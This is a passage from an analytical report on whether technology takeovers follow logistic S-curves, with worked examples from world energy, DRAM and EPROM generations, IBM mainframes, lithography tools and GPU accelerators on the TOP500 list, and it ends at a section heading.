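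An extra parameter never makes the fit to past data worse, so the final step is to test each curve's predictions. The analyst fits each curve to the data up to a cut-off, such as a 10% share, and measures how far its forecasts miss the later shares. A curve can do well from one cut-off by luck, so it is better to repeat the test from several and to include a crude forecast such as "no change" for comparison. IIASA's fit to the energy shares of 1900–1920 was a test of this kind, and the model did well.

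### Early readings and small errors

The worked example of a chip at 2% and then 5% gave a takeover time of 9.3 years, assuming that both readings were exact, but estimates of small market shares seldom are. If each reading is uncertain by one percentage point, the share may have risen from 3% to 4%, which gives a k of 0.149, a takeover time of about 29 years and a halfway mark 21 years away. Or it may have risen from 1% to 6%, which gives a k of 0.92, a takeover time of about 5 years and a halfway mark 3 years away.

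Forecasts improve with later readings. In the table, the chip follows its logistic curve exactly, every reading is still uncertain by one percentage point, and each row's forecast uses only the 2% reading and the latest one.

| Latest reading | Years since the 2% reading | Shortest takeover time | Longest takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 5 years | 29 years |
| 12% | 4 | 6.5 years | 12.7 years |
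| 26% | 6 | 7.3 years | 11.1 years |
| 47% | 8 | 7.8 years | 10.6 years |

Most of the uncertainty is gone by the time the share reaches 12%. The rest comes mainly from the 2% reading, where one percentage point is half the value. Starting from the 5% reading narrows the range in the last row to 8.5 to 10.2 years, although the data then cover two fewer years. This sensitivity is a second reason, besides the start-up period, to distrust shares below a few percent.

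The table is optimistic in one respect, since it assumes that k never changes. More accurate readings would not help with that.

### When the ceiling is unknown

Performance and total use are harder to forecast than shares because their ceiling is unknown. For example, two logistic curves can pass through the same values in years 0 and 4 even though one levels off at 20 and the other at 200.

| Year | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 200 |
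|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 13.6 | 23.1 |
| 12 | 18.6 | 80.1 |

The curves are never more than about 4% apart during the first four years, but by year 12 the higher curve is more than four times as high as the lower one. In year 4, the product on the lower curve has covered a quarter of its range, while the product on the higher curve has covered a fortieth.

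Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how quickly this problem fades. They generated artificial data from logistic curves under a variety of conditions, and fitted some 35,000 curves to them. Since they knew the true ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, they could tabulate the likely error in each, according to how noisy the data were and how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. (Modis later quoted the same result with 95% confidence.)

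*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) applies the look-up tables to real series. The curve for American oil from fracking was 30% complete in early 2018, and the margin on its ceiling was ±30%. The curve for world energy consumption was 70% complete, with a margin of ±14%, and the curve for American oil from traditional wells was 85% complete, with a margin of ±2.8%. These cases don't isolate the effect of waiting, because the series differ in noise and the margin for world energy is at 90% confidence while the other two are at 95%. They still give a fair idea of how far along a curve must be before its ceiling can be estimated precisely.

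These margins are also valid only if growth is logistic. Total American oil production had followed a logistic curve closely until about 2008, when the curve was 80% complete and the margins should have been small. Then fracking sent production sharply upward. Modis treats fracking as a mutation, a new species with its own S-curve. Both curves fit well once he separates the two methods, but a forecaster in 2007 could not have separated them.

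Early estimates of the ceiling are uncertain and tend to be too low. Wagenvoort simulated diffusion with a known ceiling and fitted curves to the early part of each run, using 10,000 runs for each length of record. The estimated growth rate was about right, but the ceiling and midpoint were biased downward, and the bias could persist when 30% of the curve was visible. Near the start, many combinations of ceiling and midpoint fit almost equally well, so small errors in the data can change the estimates greatly. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to early performance data will therefore tend to predict a plateau too soon.

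Modis had noticed the same tendency in practice. He compensates by fitting each series several times with different weights on the data and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics, correctly, that 18% was inside the margin of error, but margins that wide make the method hard to refute.

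Data from other technologies can supply some of the missing information. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) estimates a typical S-curve from the 120 histories, which range from canals to mobile phones, and then forecasts past technologies from partial data. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual level, even when the technology had covered only 5% of its range and the forecast ran decades ahead.

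A factor of two is impressive for such an early forecast, but it is still wide, since a forecast of 100 would fit any outcome from 50 to 200. The database also contains only mature technologies, each selected for having a complete S-curve, so it leaves out those that stalled at 5% of their expected use. Someone watching a new kind of chip at that stage doesn't yet know whether it will stall or complete its curve.

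### Six ways to misread an S-curve

Statistical error is only part of the problem with S-curves. Tankwa (2026) argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, a working paper from the economics institute INET Oxford, that the main problem is usually how people interpret them. The paper groups the recurring errors under level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon. Examples of each are easy to find in computing.

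Treating the quick rise and fall of one GPU model as the path of GPUs in general would be an error of level. It would be an error of stage to fit a takeover curve to quantum processors while most are still in laboratories and pilot projects. Tankwa considers overconfident fits especially likely for technologies in this formative phase.

A forecast can go wrong by mixing up what the curve measures. Tankwa insists that cumulative stocks, yearly additions, market shares and substitution are not interchangeable. In 2007, Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. If yearly revenue follows an S-curve, it levels off and stays there. If cumulative revenue does, yearly revenue peaks at the curve's midpoint and then declines toward zero. Modis preferred the second curve, barring a major change in the company, and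 thought Microsoft might be near the midpoint, but its yearly revenue has since grown several-fold.

A logistic curve can summarize a takeover well and still forecast it poorly. A curve fitted to the whole replacement of vacuum tubes by transistors describes its speed in two numbers, which makes it easy to compare with other takeovers, but a forecaster may not have been able to estimate those numbers in the first few years. It would also be a mistake to say that neural networks will replace all hand-written rules *because* they are on an S-curve. Tankwa treats S-curves as empirical regularities, not as causes or universal laws.

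A line fitted to three years of server sales may be adequate for next year's budget but worthless for predicting what data centres will contain in 2045. The further ahead the forecast runs, the more likely it is that a new rival will arrive or that the new technology's advantage over the old one will change.

Tankwa also points out that levels, logarithms and growth rates give different measures of speed. Suppose yearly sales of an accelerator go from 1 million to 2 million to 4 million. Measured in units, sales are accelerating because the yearly increase has doubled, but their logarithm has risen by the same amount each time, so on that measure growth is steady. Two people who agree on the sales figures can therefore disagree about whether sales are speeding up.

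### The energy forecasts

The best-known long test of logistic substitution is Marchetti's work on world energy. He first applied the model to it in 1977 and published the classic chart in 1987. The chart plotted market shares on a logit scale and extended the previous century's straight lines into the future. In this projection, coal kept losing share, natural gas kept gaining, and a hypothetical source called "Solfus", combining solar power and nuclear fusion, later entered the market. The chart rested on the strong claim that the few parameters that had described a hundred years of energy use would continue to describe it.

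Modis updated the chart with data to the end of 2017 and concluded that the model was "unquestionably no longer valid". Coal and natural gas had left their forecast lines and moved further away. Only oil had roughly followed its forecast, and it too had deviated during the last ten years. In his fitted figures for 2018, coal still provides about 30% of the world's energy.

Devezas and colleagues date the break to the mid-1980s, but Modis, in hindsight, finds the first departures in the mid-1960s, more than a decade before Marchetti's first paper on the subject. Supporters of the model generally expected the departures to disappear, and IIASA work still used it unchanged in 2002. Their mistake was understandable because shares had returned to their lines after earlier wars and depressions. A forecaster needs to state in advance how large a departure must be, and how long it must last, to count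 against the model.

According to Modis, Hugh Stewart had already pointed out in 1989 that the energy curves were flattening. In *Technology substitution in the energy market*, Terneus Escudero, Coppola and Marschoff (1997) found that data from several countries had scattered more widely around the model in recent decades. They got better results by redefining the market as electricity versus all other energy delivered to final users.

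In 2000, Vaclav Smil challenged Marchetti's conclusion that nobody could influence the dynamics of the energy system. He argued that many forces had begun to reshape the system on a massive scale after 1973, the year of the first oil crisis. If Modis is right that the departure began in the mid-1960s, those forces can't explain all of it. Smil's broader point that the dynamics can be influenced still holds, because a system with fixed dynamics should have returned to its old path whatever disturbed it.

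Modis accepts that the old picture failed, but he does not accept that logistic substitution failed. He redoes the analysis from 1965 with four competitors: coal and oil together, natural gas and hydropower together, nuclear power, and other renewables. The two pairs now follow fairly straight logit lines. Extending the lines to 2050, he forecasts that coal and oil will have 56% of the market, gas and hydropower 38%, other renewables 5.4% and nuclear power 1%.

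The straightness of these lines is weak evidence, because Modis says he looked for combinations that would produce straight lines. He justifies the pairs by pollution, since coal and oil are the dirtier fuels. Devezas and colleagues had instead paired oil with natural gas, because companies find and extract them in similar ways, but that grouping kept the model working only until the mid-1970s. Both arguments are reasonable, but one can find a plausible reason for almost any grouping that happens to fit.

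The new lines are also very flat. Coal and oil fall from 63% in 2018 to 56% in 2050, a substitution rate of about 0.009 a year and a takeover time of roughly 480 years. The rate in the old IIASA model was about five times as high. Over a few decades, a share that barely moves will look straight on a logit scale whether or not it follows a logistic curve.

Modis defends such forecasts by saying that they hold under "natural" conditions, meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period used for the fit. If competitors launched powerful products in that period, for instance, the trend already accounts for further launches. In his energy forecasts, a major war or the mastery of nuclear fusion would excuse a wrong forecast, but advances in artificial intelligence would not, because they had begun before the data ended. This is a sensible warning against adjusting a forecast for every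 piece of news, but it becomes a problem when the forecaster decides only afterwards which events were natural, as happened with fracking.

Modis forecasts that all renewables except hydropower will supply 908 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2050, or about 10.6 petawatt-hours. Another S-curve forecast, by Wagenvoort and colleagues, gives solar power alone between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours, with 90% confidence. They count useful energy, after conversion losses, so putting Modis's figure on the same basis would, if anything, widen the gap. Modis multiplied a forecast of market share by a forecast of total energy use, using data that ended in 2017. Wagenvoort and colleagues had several more years of data on solar growth, and they modelled the growth of solar energy directly.

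## Did generations of memory chips, mainframes and chipmaking tools replace one another logistically?

Memory chips are among the best tests of the Fisher–Pry model in computing. Each generation does the same job as the last, many buyers choose between them, and market researchers have estimated shipments since the 1970s. Mainframes and chipmaking tools are harder cases because IBM alone decided when each generation of its mainframes went on sale, and a new chipmaking tool is of little use until other firms supply the materials it needs.

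### Generations of DRAM

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is a computer's main working memory. *Measurement of DRAM Prices* (Flamm, 1993) dates the first widely used DRAM, which held 1K (1,024 bits), to 1970. From the mid-1970s, a new generation with four times the capacity of the last arrived about every three years. Virtually all technical progress came in these distinct new products, so an analyst can tell the generations apart by capacity alone. David Victor and Jesse Ausubel proposed DRAMs as "model organisms" for studying technological change, much as biologists use fast-breeding species such as fruit flies.

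Smaller changes also occur within a generation. Manufacturers typically shrank a chip three or more times during its life, and the standard 256K DRAM became a fifth faster in 1987 and 1988. By the late 1990s a single capacity came in several competing types. Dataquest's *DRAM Supply/Demand Quarterly Statistics* (1998) has separate tables for fast page mode, extended data out and synchronous versions of the 16Mb chip.

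The model by Norton and Bass suits this market well. They projected shipments, which is harder than projecting shares because it also requires predicting the size of the whole market. But a successful projection would not show that the shares were logistic. In the model, shares become logistic only once the older generation has finished spreading, and a DRAM generation rarely gets that far before the next one arrives. Tezzaron's *DRAM Pricing*, an undated white paper from a chip company, puts the peak of a generation about six years after its start, with a new generation every two or three years.

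Because the generations overlap, an analyst should compare the first generation's share with the combined share of all newer ones, rather than with the second's alone. In the Norton–Bass model, once a third generation is well established, the first two lose customers at the same rate, so the ratio between them settles at a constant. A plot of the logarithm of that ratio would then flatten out even though newer generations were still replacing the first.

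Kaldasch (2015), in *Dynamic Model of Markets of Successive Product Generations*, makes the stronger claim that competition between generations causes their market shares to follow a Fisher–Pry law. In his model, total sales depend on the life cycle of the product as a whole, while each generation's sales rise quickly to a peak and then decline in a long tail. Kaldasch reports that the model agrees with earlier studies of DRAM, but agreement with past data is a weaker test than the projection Norton and Bass attempted.

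### A changeover worked from shipments

EPROM is a close relative of DRAM that keeps its contents when the power is off and can be erased with ultraviolet light. Dataquest's *Semiconductor Industry Service* (1988), a subscription report with updates to August 1990, counts EPROM shipments by capacity and also by manufacturing process. In the late 1980s manufacturers were moving from NMOS, the older process, to CMOS, which makes chips that use less power. (The same change took place in DRAM. According to Flamm, it started with the 64K generation and was almost complete with the 1M chip.)

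The 1986 row below is calculated from Dataquest's total for 1986 and its 163% growth rate for CMOS in 1987. The last column gives the gap between the actual logit and a straight line through all four years.

| Year | NMOS, millions | CMOS, millions | CMOS share | Logit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 231 | 38 | 14% | −1.80 | −0.11 |
| 1987 | 209 | 101 | 33% | −0.73 | +0.17 |
| 1988 | 192 | 167 | 46% | −0.14 | −0.01 |
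| 1989 | 140 | 255 | 65% | +0.60 | −0.05 |

The line has a slope of 0.78 a year, which gives a takeover time of 5.6 years and a halfway mark around September 1988. It is furthest off in 1987, by a little under four percentage points. R² is 0.985, but that means very little with only four data points and two fitted parameters.

Holding back the last year is a more informative test. A line fitted to 1986 to 1988 predicts a CMOS share of 68% in 1989, and the actual share was 65%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 18 points. But a line through only 1986 and 1987 predicts 80% for 1989.

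The takeover slowed in 1988, when the logit rose by 0.59 after a rise of 1.06 the year before. Dataquest describes 1988 as a year of shortages and higher prices, and 1989 as "a buyer's paradise". NMOS sales fell by only 8% in 1988, then by 27% in 1989. Perhaps buyers who couldn't get enough CMOS chips in 1988 took NMOS ones instead, in which case limited supply would have made the logit depart from a straight line.

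CMOS gained share although it cost more at first. A 256K CMOS chip cost 16% more than its NMOS equivalent in 1987, 13% more in 1988 and 1% more in 1989. CMOS therefore had a larger share of revenue than of units. It also had a larger share of the bits shipped, because the largest chips were nearly all CMOS. In 1989 it had 65% of units, 72% of revenue and 75% of bits.

### When no generation takes the whole market

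The same shipments look quite different when sorted by capacity. Nine capacities were on sale in 1989, from 16K to 4Mb. The 256K chip sold best, but it never came close to taking the whole market.

| Year | 128K and smaller | 256K | 512K and larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| 1987 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 1988 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| 1989 | 32% | 38% | 30% |

The 256K chip followed the same pattern as coal in the energy example. It took share from smaller chips while losing share to larger ones, so its own share stayed flat for three years even as its sales grew from 118 million to 151 million. A Fisher–Pry curve fitted to its first two years would have predicted that it would take over. The 128K chip did worse and did not outsell the older 64K chip in any of the four years.

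For chips of 512K and larger, the logit of market share rose by 1.66 in the first year, 0.68 in the second and 0.60 in the third. Extrapolating from the first year's rise would have predicted a 76% share in 1989, when the actual share was 30%. A forecast that followed the usual advice to ignore shares below a few percent would have started a year later, once the chips had passed 10%, and predicted 31%.

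In Flamm's simplified picture, shipments shift quickly to a new generation of chips once it costs less per bit. The 1Mb EPROM chip reached the same price per bit as the 256K chip in 1988 and was 11% cheaper per bit in 1989, but buyers that year still bought 151 million 256K chips and only 34 million 1Mb chips. Someone with a small program to store has no use for the extra capacity. Measured in bits, however, the two were almost equal, because a 1Mb chip holds four times as much.

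The counts seem to give shares accurate to about one percentage point. Dataquest's August 1989 edition put the share of 512K and larger chips in 1988 at 20%, and its edition a year later put it at 19%. The earlier edition's forecast of 1989 EPROM revenue was 27% too high because prices collapsed, while its forecast of the share of larger chips was 30.4%, against an actual 29.7%. Neither forecast was hard to make, since the year was more than half over, but shares were clearly easier to predict than revenue.

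Early market shares do not always predict when a new generation will take over. Microcontrollers are small single-chip computers used inside appliances and other equipment. According to Dataquest's *Worldwide Microcontroller Analysis* (1987), the simplest kind, which handles four bits at a time, fell from 94% of shipments in 1975 to 75% in 1976. A Fisher–Pry line through those two shares would have put 4-bit chips below half early in 1977. But their share rose again, to 88% in 1978, and was still 82% in 1980. The whole market in 1976 was only about a million chips, and by 1978 sales of 4-bit chips alone had grown to 16 million. Dataquest's *Microcontroller Shipments* (1986) reports that 8-bit chips still had only about 46% of shipments in the last quarter of 1985. The forecast would therefore have been wrong by most of a decade, even though the newer technology was already well past the usual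 threshold of a few percent.

### IBM's control over its mainframes

In *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations*, Mahajan and Muller (1996) studied four generations of IBM mainframes: vacuum-tube machines, transistor machines, the 360 family and the 370 family. They extended the Bass model to cover both the growth of the mainframe market and the replacement of each generation by the next. They report that the extended model describes the growth of the four generations well.

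Mahajan and Muller then used it to work out when a company should launch a new generation. For a company that sells both generations, waiting protects sales of the old machine that the new one would replace, but it postpones the profit from customers who would buy only the new machine. The best date depends on profit margins, the size of the two markets, how fast customers adopt and switch, and how heavily the company discounts future profits. They find that it is usually either as soon as the new machine is ready or much later, when sales of the old generation have matured. By that rule, IBM launched both the 360 and the 370 too late.

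If they are right, a small change in margins could move the best launch date by several years, from one extreme to the other, and sales of the existing generation might give no sign of it. A forecaster could therefore know the substitution rate k exactly and still get the date of the takeover wrong.

Control over launch dates also undermines the usual reasons for expecting k to stay constant. In Peterka's derivation, rival producers each reinvest their own profits, and k comes from the difference in their costs. IBM could use the profits from one generation to build the next, set both prices, and stop making the old machine whenever it liked. The rate at which customers switched was therefore partly a business decision. (The verdict that IBM was too late has the same weakness, since it assumes that customers would have switched in the same way if the launch dates had been different.)

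No DRAM manufacturer had that much control, because a competitor could always launch first. But after a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government set minimum export prices for DRAMs, at a time when Japanese firms made 80 to 90% of world sales. Flamm found that American retail prices for 256K chips quadrupled between early 1987 and early 1988, while contract prices for large buyers rose by 60%. He suspects the agreement set off the increase but doesn't try to prove it. Revenue shares for those years are hard to interpret, since they depend on which prices the analyst uses.

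### Chipmaking tools that had to wait

Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, looked at the machines that print circuits onto silicon, a process known as lithography. The machine shines light or another beam through a patterned mask onto a wafer that has a sensitive coating, the resist. The finest detail it can print is

resolution = k1 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the beam, NA (numerical aperture) depends on the lens, and k1 depends mainly on the mask and the resist. (This k1 has nothing to do with the substitution rate.) A smaller value means finer detail.

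The study covers all ten new generations of these tools that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Four took over quickly, three took over slowly, and three never took over. Each could print finer detail than the existing leader when it appeared, and customers badly wanted finer detail, so on the simplest view of technological change, all ten should have taken over quickly.

Adner and Kapoor attribute the difference to two conditions. The first is whether the new tool could use existing masks and resists or had to wait for new ones. They measured this by counting the main trade journal's articles on each generation's mask and resist problems. The second is how much the old tool could still improve, which they measured by how much finer its best later models could print. They also interviewed 32 industry experts.

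| New masks and resists | Old tool's room to improve | New generations | Time to overtake the old tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly needed | Small | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
| Hardly needed | Large | I-line | 7 years |
| Needed | Large | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | Over 11 years on average; 157 nm never |
| Needed | Small | Electron beam, X-ray | Never |

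The 248-nanometre tool is the best documented of the slow cases. It went on sale in 1988 to replace the I-line tool, which used 365-nanometre light. Existing resists worked poorly at the shorter wavelength, and chemists needed several years to develop a new type. Conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994 and then declined sharply, and sales of the tool began to rise rapidly at about the same time. Eleven years after the new tool's launch, it overtook the old one.

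Meanwhile, a new kind of mask let the older I-line tool print details as small as 350 nanometres, down from 500. That 30% reduction, made with the same light source, nearly matched the 32% reduction the new tool would get from its shorter wavelength alone.

Adner and Kapoor found three ways in which old chipmaking tools improved while companies were developing or selling their replacements. Canon concentrated on better lenses for the old G-line tool after its rival Nikon had launched the I-line. Work on the 157-nanometre generation produced better lens materials, which then improved the 193-nanometre tools it was supposed to replace. And when a new generation was late, the industry sometimes agreed to spend its research money on the old one. An industry plan from 1991 put the limit of 248-nanometre tools at a resolution of 250 nanometres. After delays to the next generation, later plans lowered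 the target, and the tools reached 130 nanometres in 2001.

The explanation fits the ten cases, but Adner and Kapoor measured the old tool's room to improve by how much it actually improved, which a forecaster would have to judge in advance. The experts agreed about what had limited each tool, but they already knew the outcome. The bottom row of the table also supports the theory less than it appears to. The theory predicted a long delay followed by a very fast takeover, but neither electron-beam nor X-ray tools ever took over. A third rival, the G-line tool, arrived first and replaced the projection tool. Adner and Kapoor count the G-line tool's quick win as support for their view that the projection tool had been weak all along. That is a reasonable interpretation, but they had not predicted the quick win.

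They also measure speed differently from the Fisher–Pry model, counting the years from first sale to overtaking the old tool, which combines the start-up period with the takeover itself. Suppose a new tool has 1% of the market at first and 50% after eleven years. If its logit rises steadily throughout, k is 0.42 and the takeover time is 10.5 years. If its share stays at 1% for eight years and its logit then rises steadily, k is 1.53 and the takeover time is under three years. The 248-nanometre tool, which sold slowly until the resist was ready, seems closer to the second pattern. So the lithography results are mostly evidence about when a takeover starts, which the Fisher–Pry model leaves open, and less about the curve it follows afterwards.

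A smooth curve also requires many separate buying decisions, which lithography lacks. A modern tool costs over $20 million, and from 1981 to 1998 the makers of processors and DRAMs accounted for 60 to 75% of the industry's capital spending. These companies also planned together, so jumps in market share would not be surprising.

### When sales of the old technology collapse

In smooth models, the old technology declines gently at first, then faster, and finally in a long tail. Dattée (2017), in *Convex drops in technological substitutions*, argues that in many cases sales instead fall steeply at once and then gradually level off, which makes the decline a convex curve.

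The difference would matter to a manufacturer planning capacity. Suppose an old chip sells 98 million units a year in a market of 100 million, and a new chip replaces it at a k of 1. On the logistic curve, the old chip sells 340 million units over the next seven years. If its sales instead fall by 40% a year from the start, it sells 143 million.

An earlier simulation by Dattee and colleagues offers an explanation. Simulated buyers compare technologies by performance for the price, and most wait until they have enough information before they buy. Many are therefore still considering the old technology when a new one offers better value, and they switch to considering the new one at about the same time. The old technology loses these future customers long before its existing users have replaced what they own. The simulation can also produce a burst of improvement in the old technology that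 delays its replacement, as happened with the I-line tool.

DRAM is the only computing case that Dattée and colleagues cite as evidence for the sudden drop; their other example is the replacement of VHS tapes by DVDs. That makes it harder to use DRAM as the standard example of logistic substitution, as Kaldasch does. The two views may be closer than they seem, because Kaldasch also finds lopsided sales with a long tail, and his claim is about shares, while Dattée and colleagues write about sales.

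Sales can fall sharply even when market share follows a logistic curve. NMOS EPROM sales fell by 17 million units in 1988 and by 52 million in 1989, to 140 million. Extending the 1986–1988 logit line to 1989 and multiplying the resulting share by the actual size of the market gives 125 million, so sales fell less than the logistic curve predicted. To show a convex drop, an analyst has to compare the fall with the fitted curve's prediction.

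Suppliers can cause a real drop in an older chip's sales by leaving the market. In 1990 Dataquest expected major American and Japanese manufacturers to stop making EPROMs of 128K and below and to move their capital to larger chips. If several suppliers leave within a year or two, sales can fall faster than they would have through buyers' choices alone.

### Tubes, transistors and core memory

The two most famous replacements in computer hardware are transistors for vacuum tubes and semiconductor chips for magnetic-core memory, which stored each bit in a tiny magnetic ring. Both were changes of paradigm, so they would test the Fisher–Pry model at that level better than any DRAM generation would. But there seems to be no consistent yearly series of shares for either one that is good enough for such a test.

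Sales figures exist for semiconductor memory but not for the core memory it replaced. *Semiconductor Memory Markets* (2013), a table in the Computer History Museum's archive, gives world sales of the main type of semiconductor memory as $157 million in 1973, $280 million in 1974, $295 million in 1975 and $444 million in 1976. Without matching sales of core memory, we can't calculate semiconductor memory's share. In 1975, for instance, semiconductor sales grew by only 5%. If core sales fell by 20% that year, the logit of semiconductor memory's share rose by 0.28 and the takeover was progressing, but if core sales grew by 10%, the logit fell. Dollar figures would also understate the change if the price per bit was falling faster for semiconductor memory than for core.

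The study by Mahajan and Muller comes closest to testing the change from tubes to transistors, because IBM's first two generations differed in this way. Their model's good fit is some evidence that a change of paradigm can look orderly in one company's sales. But the study covers only IBM, and it examines the growth of each generation, not whether the logit line is straight. In some markets, the change may also have been too quick to test. Adner and Kapoor cite transistors in minicomputers as a technology that came to dominate within a few quarters. Yearly data would then contain only one or two readings between 10% and 90%, too few to distinguish one curve from another.

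The remaining evidence is indirect. Eight of the ten lithography generations used light, and seven of those eight eventually took over. The other two, which used electrons or X-rays and come nearest to a new paradigm, both failed. Ten cases are far too few to estimate a reliable success rate. But Adner and Kapoor included every tool that went on sale, so their sample is less biased toward winners than examples like the transistor, which people remember because it succeeded.

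The more general difference is how much else has to change. A buyer of EPROMs could replace an NMOS chip with a CMOS chip of the same capacity and leave the rest of the product much as it was. The factory had to change much more than the customer did, and the logit line was fairly straight. A 248-nanometre tool was a smaller departure in principle, since it still shone a lamp or laser through a mask, but its users needed a new chemistry before they could benefit from it.

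So the logistic curve's success between versions of a technology carries over to a change of paradigm only when buyers can swap the new technology for the old without waiting for anything else. Where they need new materials, software or skills, the record of DRAM and EPROM is little help in predicting when the takeover will begin or whether it will happen. Once the new technology has everything it depends on and holds about 10% of the market, a logit line is a reasonable way to forecast the next year or two. The microcontroller makers of 1976 had also passed that point, however, so such a forecast can still be wrong.

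## Are GPUs and other accelerators taking over from CPUs along a logistic curve?

An accelerator is a chip that does certain calculations much faster than a computer's general-purpose processor, the CPU. Most accelerators in use today are GPUs. Each core of a CPU can follow its own sequence of instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simple units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. That suits neural networks, because most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers.

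The CPU still runs the program. It loads the data, sends the heavy calculations to the GPU and collects the results, which is why Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022), in *Reinventing High Performance Computing*, call the GPU the CPU's co-processor. Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on a CPU, and a GPU can do 90 of those minutes' work 20 times faster. The program now takes 14.5 minutes, and the CPU's part takes 10 of them, or 69%. Speeding up the CPU would then save more time than speeding up the GPU by the same factor.

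So accelerators and CPUs are partly complements, and sales of both can grow together. Accelerated machines do compete with machines that have only CPUs, and the share to measure is the fraction of computers that contain an accelerator. (Even this boundary is a little blurred. AMD's MI300A combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, and some CPUs now have their own units for working on rows of numbers.)

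### Vector machines, microprocessors and clusters

The best long record is the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. It ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. Owners choose whether to submit a result, and many don't. The Next Platform complained in *Top500 Supers* (2024) that the list omits two of the most powerful Chinese machines and dozens of large AI systems, and includes many service providers' machines that do no scientific computing.

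The list began during an earlier takeover, in which microprocessors replaced vector machines. Vector machines, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, had dominated supercomputing since the Cray-1 of 1976, according to *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (2026). In 1990 Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory predicted that they would not keep up with microprocessors, which were cheap, mass-produced single-chip processors. Builders began linking hundreds of microprocessors into "massively parallel" machines, which succeeded because they gave more performance for the money, as *The marketplace for high performance computers* (1999) explains.

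Massively parallel machines spread very unevenly across countries. TOP500 (1994) put them at 43% of installed performance worldwide, but at 59% in the United States and 8% in Japan, where large companies made vector machines. The American and Japanese logits differ by 2.8, which is equivalent to seven years of substitution at a rate of 0.4 a year. A logistic curve fitted to the world total would have averaged countries at quite different stages.

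Massively parallel machines soon faced competition in turn, including from clusters, which are groups of fairly ordinary computers joined by a fast network. Lippert's *Recent development and perspectives of machines for lattice QCD* gives the share of clusters on the list as 5.6% in November 2000, 8.6% a year later, 18.6% in November 2002 and 29.7% in June 2003. A line through the logits of these four shares has a slope of 0.76 a year, which gives a takeover time of 5.7 years and a halfway mark in the autumn of 2004. That seems about right, since Reed and colleagues report that clusters made up the majority of *new* systems on the list by 2004.

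Clusters were delayed by a supporting technology, as were the chipmaking tools that needed new resists. Lippert notes that experiments with clusters began in 1994, but that affordable networks did not become fast enough to match the processors until about 1999. Clusters then took over quickly.

Vector machines never quite disappeared. Japan's Earth Simulator, which uses vector processors, still ranked 189th on the June 2026 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026). GPUs also revived the basic idea of vector machines, which is to apply one instruction to many numbers.

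### Counting accelerated systems

The accelerator series is worth fitting only from about 2011, because earlier shares are too small. Nvidia, the largest GPU maker, had its accelerators in 70 listed machines in November 2015, after five years of growth at nearly 50% a year. That implies about ten machines, or 2% of the list, in late 2010.

The counts for 2011 and 2012 come from The Register's *Accelerators tag team in Top500 supercomputer CPU smackdown* (2012), and the next three from TOP500's *Highlights* (2013) and its 2014 and 2015 editions. TechCentral.ie's *Mid-range machines surge in supercomputer Top500 list* and TechRadar's *Nvidia, Intel chips continue to dominate the HPC landscape* each give one count. Neither article is dated, but their other figures point to the June 2017 and June 2021 lists. The 2024 count comes from The Next Platform, the 2025 count from TOP500's *Highlights*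 (2026), and the latest from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Sources sometimes disagree by one or two machines, which makes no difference here.

The last two columns are forecasts from straight lines fitted to the logits. One line uses the five readings up to 2015, and the other adds the 2017 reading to cover the whole first half of the period.

| List | Accelerated systems | Share | Logit | Forecast from 2011–2015 | Forecast from 2011–2017 |
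|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2011 | 39 | 8% | −2.47 | | |
| Nov 2012 | 62 | 12% | −1.96 | | |
| Nov 2013 | 53 | 11% | −2.13 | | |
| Nov 2014 | 75 | 15% | −1.73 | | |
| Nov 2015 | 104 | 21% | −1.34 | | |
| June 2017 | 88 | 18% | −1.54 | 26% | |
| June 2021 | 145 | 29% | −0.90 | 49% | 35% |
| June 2024 | 193 | 39% | −0.46 | 67% | 47% |
| Nov 2025 | 255 | 51% | 0.04 | 74% | 53% |
| Nov 2026 | 291 | 58% | 0.33 | 79% | 58% |

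The line fitted to data up to 2015 has a slope of 0.25 a year and reaches 50% in the summer of 2021. Accelerated machines passed half of the list in the second half of 2025, four years later than forecast. By November 2026 the forecast was 20 percentage points too high, even though the share had already been well above the usual threshold of a few percent when the forecast began.

Adding the 2017 reading lowers the slope to 0.18 and gives exactly the right share for November 2026, but I would not call that a success for the Fisher–Pry model.

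The same line was nearly nine points too high in 2024, and it later became accurate only because the takeover sped up. The logit rose by 0.15 a year between 2017 and 2024 and has risen by 0.33 a year since. Adding a single reading also moved the forecast halfway mark from 2021 to early 2025, so the forecast depended heavily on one list.

Accelerators' share of the list also lags behind what people are buying. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) examined the 45 machines that joined in November 2025. Of these, 34 (76%) had accelerators, compared with 51% of the whole list. Only 27 machines joined in November 2026, the fewest ever. At that pace it would take more than nine years to replace all 500, so old purchases will affect the share for a long time.

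### Measuring by performance

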